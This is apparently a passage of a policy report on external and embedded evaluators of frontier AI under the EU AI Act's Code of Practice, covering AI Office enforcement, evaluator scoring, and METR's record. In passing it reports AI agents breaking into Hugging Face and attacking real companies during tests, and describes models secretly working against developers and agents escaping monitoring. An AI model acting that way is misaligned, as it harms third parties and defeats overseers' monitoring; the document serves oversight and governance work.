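An evaluator can close most of these gaps by writing the rules on retaliation and delay into its contract before it starts work. A signatory has little reason to refuse, because it must already accept the same terms from every evaluator it admits after release. If it refuses, the evaluator should consider whether it would be free to report unfavourable findings.

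### The case for embedded evaluators

Even an evaluator with full access and a fair contract usually tests one model over a few weeks. In September 2026, after a series of incidents, several AI companies said they would go further by embedding outside evaluators. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, embedded evaluators would have access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation.

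Supporters of embedding argue that some dangers arise long before a model is ready for sale. In the summer of 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Evaluators cannot learn this by prompting the model. Apollo has an interest in promoting embedding, since it says it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but this does not affect its point about timing.

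The Code already requires signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators only for the full assessment. A company could therefore comply without embedding anyone. Embedding an evaluator also does not by itself meet the requirement for an outside model evaluation, because someone who spends six months reviewing a company's monitoring system may never test the new model for biological risk.

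### Four proposals for embedding evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter sets the most demanding standard for access. Evaluators would get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including access to its systems, data, tools and offices, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. They could speak to relevant staff one to one and take concerns directly to the board. The company could redact their published findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could also publish the terms of the arrangement and explain where they disagree with each other.

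*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, focuses on what evaluators should examine. Two of its authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, helped lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They and their co-authors want companies to start now with at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals people intend. Assessments would be continuous, with a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns, and evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

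GovAI also argues that embedding evaluators can be safer for the company than other ways of giving them deep access. The evaluators work under the company's security controls, so the company does not have to send parameters or confidential documents to another organisation's servers.

Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. The principles concern one type of loss of control, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Say a company claims that it monitors every agent running on its systems. An embedded evaluator could check the list of agents that ran last Tuesday against the monitoring logs. If 4 of 900 agents do not appear in the logs, the claim is false, and the evaluator can investigate what those agents were doing. An outsider with access only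 to the model could not make this check. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

Some researchers had proposed more thorough outside scrutiny before the companies made their promises. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, described four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are standard in more established industries.

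The AI Office has not yet taken a position. In its call for experts to join an online workshop in January 2027, it asks for written proposals, which it will use to choose participants. It asks whether embedded evaluators need qualifications beyond the baseline for other evaluators, how to take account of confidential past work, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks what evaluators could see, how long they would stay, and how to settle disputes over the scope of their work. The European Commission also wants views on when a provider may redact or delay a report, and on how to show readers of a redacted report whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

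### Whether closeness weakens independence

Employee-like access makes an evaluator's conclusions more independent in the sense that they depend less on what the company chooses to disclose. An evaluator who works inside the company can read the original incident record, talk to the engineer who wrote it, and notice a problem that no one thought to mention.

Deeper access also makes evaluators more reliant on the company. The company supplies their accounts, computers and perhaps desks, and can cancel a building pass in minutes. Evaluators may become friends with the people whose work they assess, or start to see them as future colleagues. Because nearly everything evaluators see is confidential, the company also has more grounds for redacting what they write.

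Continuous work also adds to the problem because it costs more than one test. The nonprofit in the earlier example took €400,000 from a provider, or 4% of its €10 million budget. If it placed six people inside the provider for a year at €250,000 each, including overheads, the fee would be €1.5 million. That would be 15% of the same budget, which is the threshold EU law uses for financial auditors.

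None of this automatically disqualifies an embedded evaluator under the Code, since using the provider's computers for an assessment does not by itself make the evaluator dependent on the provider. A large organisation with six embedded staff and plenty of other work can still be independent, but it would be hard to call a small one independent if its entire staff worked inside a single provider.

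Employee-like access probably does more good than harm, as long as the company cannot influence a report by threatening to withdraw access. A multi-year contract like the one described earlier would remove much of that threat. Evaluators can also publish a list of the access requests the company refused. A colleague who has never worked inside the company could review the conclusions before publication.

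The Commission's call mentions two further safeguards, rotating individual evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period. Rotation makes close friendships less likely, but a newcomer may need months to learn how a large company's systems work. If the organisation replaces one member of a team of six every four months, each person stays for two years and five colleagues can train each newcomer.

Better access also does not solve the scientific problems of evaluation. Reuel told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluations move from a model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Embedded evaluators will often study whole systems and interacting agents, so they should be especially careful not to overstate their certainty.

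### Dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether employees there would. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to its safety leadership. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, the three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

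Two of the researchers had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had let people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine internal records. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

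KJZZ also quoted Balesni, who said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It agreed with the letter that advanced models need to stay open to monitoring, said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and promised to announce details within weeks.

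The public statements do not show who is right. OpenAI gave no details of the violations, citing the privacy of employment matters, so outsiders cannot check its account. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and their view of the company's motives is an inference. Both sides agree that the dispute involved contact with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the researchers were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

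The Code offers little help to an employee in Korbak's position. The retaliation rule in Measure 3.5 protects evaluators but not the staff who talk to them. Under Measure 8.3, on risk culture, one example of good practice is that a signatory does not retaliate against people who give the competent authorities information about systemic risks. That could cover an engineer who contacts the AI Office, but not one who talks to METR, which is not an authority.

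A signatory that embeds evaluators should therefore agree with them on written rules for its staff before the work begins. The rules should specify what employees may discuss freely and which documents need approval, and name the person who decides doubtful cases. Employees who follow the rules in good faith should be protected from discipline. An engineer who gets an awkward question could then check the rules or ask that person, and would have less reason to avoid the evaluator.

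## How the AI Office judges the choice of evaluator

The AI Office learns of a signatory's choice of evaluator from the Model Report, which the signatory submits when it places a model on the market. The Code does not require the Office to approve the evaluator in advance. After receiving the report, the Office can ask questions, test the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model or fine the signatory. It is also developing a system for scoring evaluators, which would let it judge the choice without relying only on the signatory's explanation.

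### What goes into the Model Report

Commitment 7 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out what the report must contain. Three of its measures concern outside evaluators.

| Measure | What the signatory provides | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | How it decided to release the model, including whether and how outside evaluators informed the decision | Whether the findings arrived in time to change anything |
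| 7.3 | Evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the access and resources that internal and external teams received | Whether outsiders got less than the internal team, and whether the scores fit what the model did |
| 7.4 | Any available reports by outside evaluators, and an explanation of the choice of evaluator or a justification for having none | Whether the evaluator was qualified, or whether an exemption applied |

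The Code does not specify how detailed the explanation in Measure 7.4 has to be. A signatory could write that it chose "a leading organisation with deep experience", which gives the Office nothing to verify. A useful explanation of the choice of evaluators for cyber offence might state that two of the four testers had spent five years breaking into corporate networks professionally, that other developers use the team's published test method, and that the team queried the model through the signatory's interface and never had a copy of its parameters.

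Measure 7.4 requires signatories to explain their choice of evaluator based on the evaluator's qualifications. A careful signatory would add evidence of independence, such as the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the signatory's fees. If different teams tested for different risks, the signatory needs to explain its choice of each team.

A signatory that used no evaluator has to show which exemption applies. For a failed search, the best evidence is a dated copy of the call, a list of the organisations the signatory approached, their replies, and the reason it rejected each applicant. The signatory should keep these papers, because the Code requires detailed records of risk management to be retained for at least ten years, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its overview of the Code.

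The Model Report may not show which evaluators a signatory decided not to use. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, cites Anthropic, which did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith. Measure 7.4 covers the evaluators a signatory used, so a decision to leave out an experienced one could go unexplained unless the AI Office asked about it.

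More broadly, she objects that the Code makes providers justify some of their decisions but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where a provider must make a value judgement. Each provider would explain what it decided at each point, and the Office could compare the answers. The choice of evaluator would fit well on this list. If five companies had to state in the same format whom they considered and why they chose one team, a company that always picked the least experienced applicant would stand out.

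### When the AI Office sees it

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report first. The interim report must cover the reasons for releasing the model and any changes in the wider risk landscape. It does not have to include the Measure 7.4 explanation of why the signatory chose its evaluator, so the Office might not see that explanation until three weeks after the model's release.

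Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. The public therefore sees less than the AI Office, which gives evaluators another reason to secure a contractual right to publish.

### Requests for information

The Commission, whose enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, will usually start with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for the documents the provider must keep under the Act, or for any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent,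 and the scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send one.

"Any further information" could include the contract with the evaluator, its conflict-of-interest policy, or the emails in which the signatory turned down other candidates. But Article 91 covers only providers, so if the Office wants to know how an evaluator tested for sandbagging, it has to either ask the signatory, which may not know, or hope the evaluator answers voluntarily. This is another reason for the contract to let the evaluator speak to the Office directly.

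### Testing the model again

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, according to the European Commission's text of the article.

A second evaluation is the most direct check on the first evaluator's work. Suppose a signatory's evaluator reports that a model completed 15% of a set of hacking tasks, but the AI Office's experts get it to complete 45% of comparable tasks. The first team may have lacked skill, time or access. The Model Report's description of access should help the Office work out which, because a lack of skill is a more likely explanation if the team had a month and everything it asked for than if it had three days and no helpful-only version of the model.

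The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. Pisonero Hernández, reporting for Agence Europe before the enforcement powers took effect, put the AI Office's staff at 140, with 40 working on AI safety. If ten providers each released two models a year and had them tested for four risks, the Office would receive 80 sets of external results a year. Forty people with other duties could read all of these but repeat only a few of the tests. Signatories can therefore expect the Office to rely mostly on documents and to do its own testing where the documents look wrong.

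### Corrective measures and fines

According to the recitals to the Act (European Union, 2024), the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk or restrict the availability of its model. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. A poor choice of evaluator alone would rarely justify this. More likely, the provider would come under pressure to have another team repeat the evaluation.

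Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% limit is higher for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €2 billion risks up to €60 million. A company with €100 million still risks up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, and the amount depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration.

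The same limits on fines apply when a company ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. A signatory that honestly describes a mediocre evaluator has to defend a weak risk assessment. If the signatory tells the Office that it has no financial ties to an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from it, it may also face a fine for the false statement, which is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

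### The first requests, August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. He says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

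Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to external evaluators and what the developers did with safety recommendations from outside. She also mentioned protecting models from theft and monitoring how people use them after release.

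Both questions about evaluators concern how a company treats them after choosing them. Virkkunen did not mention their qualifications or independence, though the requests are not public and may cover both. The second question follows from Measure 7.2. If an evaluator recommended a stronger filter on biology questions and the company released the model without one, the company should be able to explain why.

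Reports differ on how many companies had to answer. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq apply that figure to the requests about copyright and training data, and say that the safety requests were a separate set sent to developers of some of the most advanced models. Their version is more plausible where evaluators are concerned, because only providers of models with systemic risk have duties under Article 55, and far fewer than 30 companies provide such models.

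In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes her as saying that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The two companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests concerned the summer's hacking incidents, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) points out that a request is only a step before any formal investigation.

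It is slightly unclear whether a company can safely ignore a first request for information. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can fine a company that does not answer the second. But Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", without distinguishing between first and second requests, and Mondaq's commentary treats failure to answer as punishable. A company that waits for the second letter gains a few weeks at most and gives the Office a reason to examine it more closely.

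The AI Office has other ways to learn about a bad choice of evaluator. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a lead scientific adviser for model testing. An employee could, for example, tell the Office that the company replaced an evaluator after a critical report, a fact that a Model Report is unlikely to include.

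### A proposed score for evaluators

These powers help the AI Office find out whom a signatory chose and why, but they do not define how much expertise or independence is enough. In June 2026 the Office invited experts to help it develop more detailed requirements. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July, where the Office presented a proposal. On 21 October it published a report on the workshop.

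The European Commission describes the aim as "developing and communicating (parts of) a system for scoring external evaluators". The system would score evaluators on qualification, meaning knowledge of the field and the skills needed to assess systemic risks, and on independence, meaning freedom from the provider's influence.

The participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded during the workshop and in the written report.

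The Commission's event page summarises the discussion in those general terms. It does not give the individual criteria, the scoring levels, any pass mark or the substance of the participants' concerns, so readers cannot use it to work out how a particular evaluator would score. Anyone preparing a Model Report should consult the downloadable workshop report, *Requirements for Qualified Evaluators*.

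That report gives the AI Office's current views and does not amend the Code. The Office says these views may change as the field develops, so a signatory that uses the criteria should record the date of the criteria. If it appoints an evaluator in March and the Office raises its expectations in May, the record will show that the choice was reasonable at the time, although the Office may still apply the higher expectations to the next model.

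On the event page, the Commission writes that the involvement of external evaluators is "set out in" Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and "specified in" the Code. Article 55(1)(b) does not mention external evaluators. If the Commission reads it as calling for them, a provider that has not signed the Code will find it harder to argue that internal testing is enough. However, a sentence on a web page is weak evidence of the Commission's legal position.

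Second, the page contains nothing specific about information security. The Office presented its proposal two weeks before Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies during tests. If the Office had designed the scoring system after that disclosure, it would probably have given some weight to containment, and it could still do so.

Third, the words "parts of" suggest the Office may keep some of the system confidential. This would make it harder for evaluators to tailor their paperwork to the score, but also harder for honest evaluators to find out what they need to improve.

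The choice of participants may also have influenced the discussion. According to the European Commission's call, applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of thought leadership in AI governance, or both. People with this background are well placed to judge whether a criterion makes sense, but established evaluators also benefit from criteria that reward a long record. A team that had not yet completed an evaluation would have struggled to get a place at the workshop.

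### How scores could combine

Anyone designing a scoring system has to decide whether an evaluator's strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The following example compares the specialist firm from earlier, which gets 60% of its income from one provider, with the nonprofit that gets 4%. The scores, out of ten, are invented and not based on the AI Office's system.

| Evaluator | Knowledge of the risk | Skill in testing | Independence from this provider | Average |
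|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist firm | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If only the average counts, the firm is the better choice, even though the provider could put it out of business. If an evaluator needs at least five points in every column, only the nonprofit qualifies. The second rule fits the Code better because expertise and independence are separate conditions there.

If the Office required a minimum score of eight points for independence, neither candidate would pass, and the provider could then claim the exemption for providers that search for a qualified evaluator but fail to find one. While evaluators are scarce, a minimum that is slightly too high could therefore lead to less outside testing than one that is slightly too low.

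The Office also has to score an evaluator's expertise separately for each risk and its independence separately for each provider. The specialist firm depends on one provider but might be entirely independent of another, and its expertise may cover only one risk. With five evaluators, four providers and four risks, there are 80 combinations. The Office could cover them all by combining 20 judgements of expertise with 20 of independence, because expertise does not depend on the provider and independence does not depend on the risk. It would have to repeat the independence judgements more often, since a single new contract can change an evaluator's finances within weeks.

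### Scoring or accreditation

The main alternative is accreditation, in which an authorised body checks an organisation against set requirements and formally confirms that it is competent to do a certain kind of work. EU product safety law relies heavily on it. In their paper for Interface, Soder and Oueslati called for "a clear accreditation scheme for the network of evaluators", along with active oversight by the AI Office. They hoped that providers would then feel confident sharing sensitive information with evaluators.

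In its June call, the Commission explained that the Network of Evaluators consists of people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in one of two workshops, in December 2024 and April 2025. Membership is therefore not a mark of quality.

With accreditation, a signatory would know before signing a contract that the AI Office accepted the evaluator's competence. A score gives less certainty, because the Office may disagree with the signatory about a candidate's score or about what score is enough. But a score can distinguish an outstanding team from an adequate one, whereas both would receive the same accreditation certificate.

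The obvious problem for small evaluators is the cost of accreditation. If it took €60,000 in fees and staff time, that would be 0.6% of the annual budget of a nonprofit with €10 million, but 12% for a team with €500,000. The smaller team could recover the cost after four clients if each accepted the certificate in place of its own checks, and if those checks would otherwise have cost the team €15,000 per client in staff time. But a new team may not have four clients for years, and if accreditation is compulsory, it cannot earn anything from this work until it has paid.

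But accreditation can also help newcomers. A provider has little reason to trust a newly founded evaluator. A certificate from a body the AI Office recognises would give the provider a reason, and would help a new evaluator much more than it would help a well-known one.

Scoring has no such entry fee, so a new team could take on work straight away, but it might never get any. A signatory that wants a choice it can easily explain in its Model Report will pick the evaluator with the highest score. If scores depend on past evaluations, established teams will get the work and their scores will rise further, while the new team's score stays the same. The Office could reduce this problem by crediting the experience of individual team members, as the Code's list of qualifications does. It could also record "not enough evidence" separately from a low score, so that signatories don't mistake an unknown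 team for a bad one.

Strict standards for financial independence would be hard on small evaluators under either scoring or accreditation. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Outside money could reduce that dependence. If a new firm's only income is €300,000 from one provider, a public grant of €500,000 would reduce that provider's share from 100% to 37.5%. Soder and Oueslati recommended grants and competitions, and wanted member states to consider building up government evaluation teams. A grant programme may help new evaluators more than the choice between scoring and accreditation.

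The state of the science is a reason to prefer scoring to accreditation, at least for now. An accreditation body needs settled requirements to check against, and boiler inspectors have had a long time to develop theirs. The first TÜV, Germany's best-known type of inspection organisation, grew out of an association that local entrepreneurs founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. AI evaluators are still far from having settled requirements. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. A certificate could lead the public to think the methods are more reliable than the evaluators themselves believe.

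A score can also mislead, since the difference between 6.8 and 7.1 may mean nothing. But three or four broad levels would avoid this false precision, and the Office can revise its criteria as methods improve without withdrawing anyone's certificate.

Certification and scoring can be combined. Information security has established standards and auditors, so a certificate for it would be feasible soon, and an evaluator could show the same one to every provider. Knowledge of a risk and skill in testing for it are suited to scoring, with a separate score for each risk. Independence needs to be checked again for every contract, because neither a certificate nor an earlier score can show whether a team member is now negotiating a job with the provider.

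## Whether existing evaluation nonprofits qualify

No regulator publishes a list of qualified evaluators, so a signatory has to judge for itself whether an organisation meets the criteria. It has few candidates to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

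Six of the better-known evaluation organisations are METR, Transluce, SecureBio, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which is no longer a nonprofit. METR has the strongest case for qualifying, but only for loss of control. SecureBio has relevant expertise in biology. None of the six has clearly shown that it is qualified to evaluate cyber offence or harmful manipulation.

### What these organisations tested in 2026

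The table draws on METR's dated list of its own work, NPR's report of SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra, and a summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

| Published in 2026 | Evaluator | What it examined | Access and time | Model evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | METR | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | No, a review of Anthropic's reasoning |
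| 26 March | METR | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | Three weeks for one person | No, a test of safeguards |
| 19 May | METR | Risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The most capable internal models, with raw chains-of-thought | In part |
| 26 June | METR | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, with raw chains-of-thought | Yes |
| 26 August | METR | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Six days on site | No, an incident investigation |
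| 22 September | METR | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Access before release | Yes |
| By early October | SecureBio | Biological capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Four business days before release | Yes |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | Three weeks for two people | No, a test of safeguards |

Only three of the eight are plainly model evaluations, which Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires. The others may be just as useful to the public, but a signatory that cited METR's review of its risk report as its external evaluation would be relying on an outsider's opinion of the signatory's own tests.

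All the work in the table concerns loss of control or biology. Outsiders also tested several companies' models for cyber offence in 2026, but none of these six organisations appears in the accounts of those tests.

### METR's expertise

METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents.

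METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. If the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours. This measures what a model can do on its own, and a model with a long time horizon may still follow instructions.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes other methods for studying behaviour, including analysing a company's internal incidents and checking whether training has hidden evidence of more serious problems. It also covers whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

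METR therefore meets the expertise condition for loss of control. A signatory should be cautious about inferring from METR's software tasks that it also meets the condition for cyber offence. Writing a program and breaking into a defended network require some of the same skills, but an evaluator of cyber offence also has to know how real attackers choose targets and avoid detection.

### What METR could see and publish

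OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chains of thought, a guide to setting the model up for coding tasks, and answers to a risk questionnaire. This access is close to AL1, the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. METR's list of what it received does not include activations, gradients or the ability to retrain the model.

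The conditions on publication are a bigger concern. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". The Code requires an evaluator to be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions. OpenAI could argue that it controlled only the publication, and it was entitled to protect the sensitive information it had given METR. But a company with an unlimited right of approval can block publication of a conclusion it dislikes, and an evaluator that knows this may soften the text in advance.

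METR had better terms elsewhere, or at least gave readers more information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents used inside four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A signatory could keep its right of review and still meet the Code's condition by limiting the review to a list of confidential facts, setting a deadline, and letting METR publish a similar statement.

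METR also appears willing to publish findings a company does not want. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In September, METR released a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic, and in the autumn it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report.

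At least one company kept working with METR after a critical report. This is some evidence of METR's independence, but it is a single case, and METR was criticising an argument about models already in use. A finding that delayed a profitable release would be a harder test of the relationship.

### METR's security

METR (2026) said in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Unreleased models get animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers whether controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over several months.

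Two incidents followed within three months, and METR (2026) described them in a post on 31 August. In March, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server using an app with a bug that silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server, stole a key to publicly available models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR learned from a tip-off that it was a target. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished results. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models but also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR says the attackers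 had interacted with the tool incidentally, but it reports no evidence that they found the bug.

METR's account includes most of what a signatory should look for in an incident history. It gives dates, causes, losses and fixes. METR's security consultant, the firm Calif, checked the findings on the March theft. METR has since appointed a security lead, moved its public applications onto separate infrastructure, and added alerts for unusual spending. It believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

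This is probably enough to meet the security condition for an evaluator that queries a model through the provider's interface. It would not be enough if METR held a model's parameters on its own servers, where it could face the professional attackers that signatories have to consider. METR took three weeks to notice one thief who was using its credits at a rate of $200,000 a week.

Signatories also need to know whether METR can prevent a model from acting outside the test environment. In an initial scan, METR found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside its evaluations, and it promised a more detailed update.

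### METR's money

METR accepts no fees from AI companies for its risk assessments. According to METR, it relies on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

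In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were reportedly $13.6 million, although METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced about $17 million from that source alone. The figures are hard to compare because donors may pay their commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, but METR may never have that much to spend in a year.

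METR receives no fees, so it is far below the 15% threshold for financial auditors. But its free computing credits complicate the comparison, because METR uses them for "evaluations, research, and engineering", and they therefore also cover work it would otherwise fund itself.

The theft in March gives a rough idea of how much the credits are worth. The thief was using $200,000 of credits a week, a rate of $10.4 million a year, and METR missed this partly because its own evaluations use so much. If METR's legitimate use is also worth $10.4 million a year, and donors pay the $71 million over three years (about $24 million a year), the credits would make up about 30% of METR's total resources. Both assumptions could be well off. Several companies supply the credits, so each company's share would be smaller.

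METR could probably survive without any one company's credits, because it could use donations to buy access to public models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones. As NPR noted, METR wrote in one report that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". On this evidence, METR doesn't depend financially on any one provider, but its research depends on several of them continuing to give it access.

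METR's contract with the AI Office raises a different problem. METR advises the Office on how to assess loss of control, and the Office judges whether METR was a suitable choice when a signatory uses it as an evaluator. Officials who rely on METR's advice would find it awkward to conclude that METR lacked expertise. The Office could have other staff review Model Reports from signatories that chose METR. The contract does not make METR less independent of providers, which is the kind of independence relevant under the Code.

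### Staff ties and the argument over donors

METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. Some people who worked directly on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. He is right that this is hard to avoid in a small field, but that is a weaker excuse for failing to disclose a tie. METR's checklist left out the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI, although METR (2025) had already announced his move in a progress report.

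In November, Bak-Coleman argued that donors and staff tie the AI Evaluator Forum's members to the AI industry, and his argument also applies to METR's funding. The forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, which he reads as allowing donors' stakes to go undisclosed. METR's own ban on money from frontier company employees only partly addresses his argument. It rules out the most direct source of industry money, but still allows donations from outside investors and from foundations that own shares.

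A more specific accusation had circulated in September. The Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped fund METR through the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim but said it had not verified it.

According to Protos, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value could cost the vehicle up to $77 million, more than the total commitments METR announced in August.

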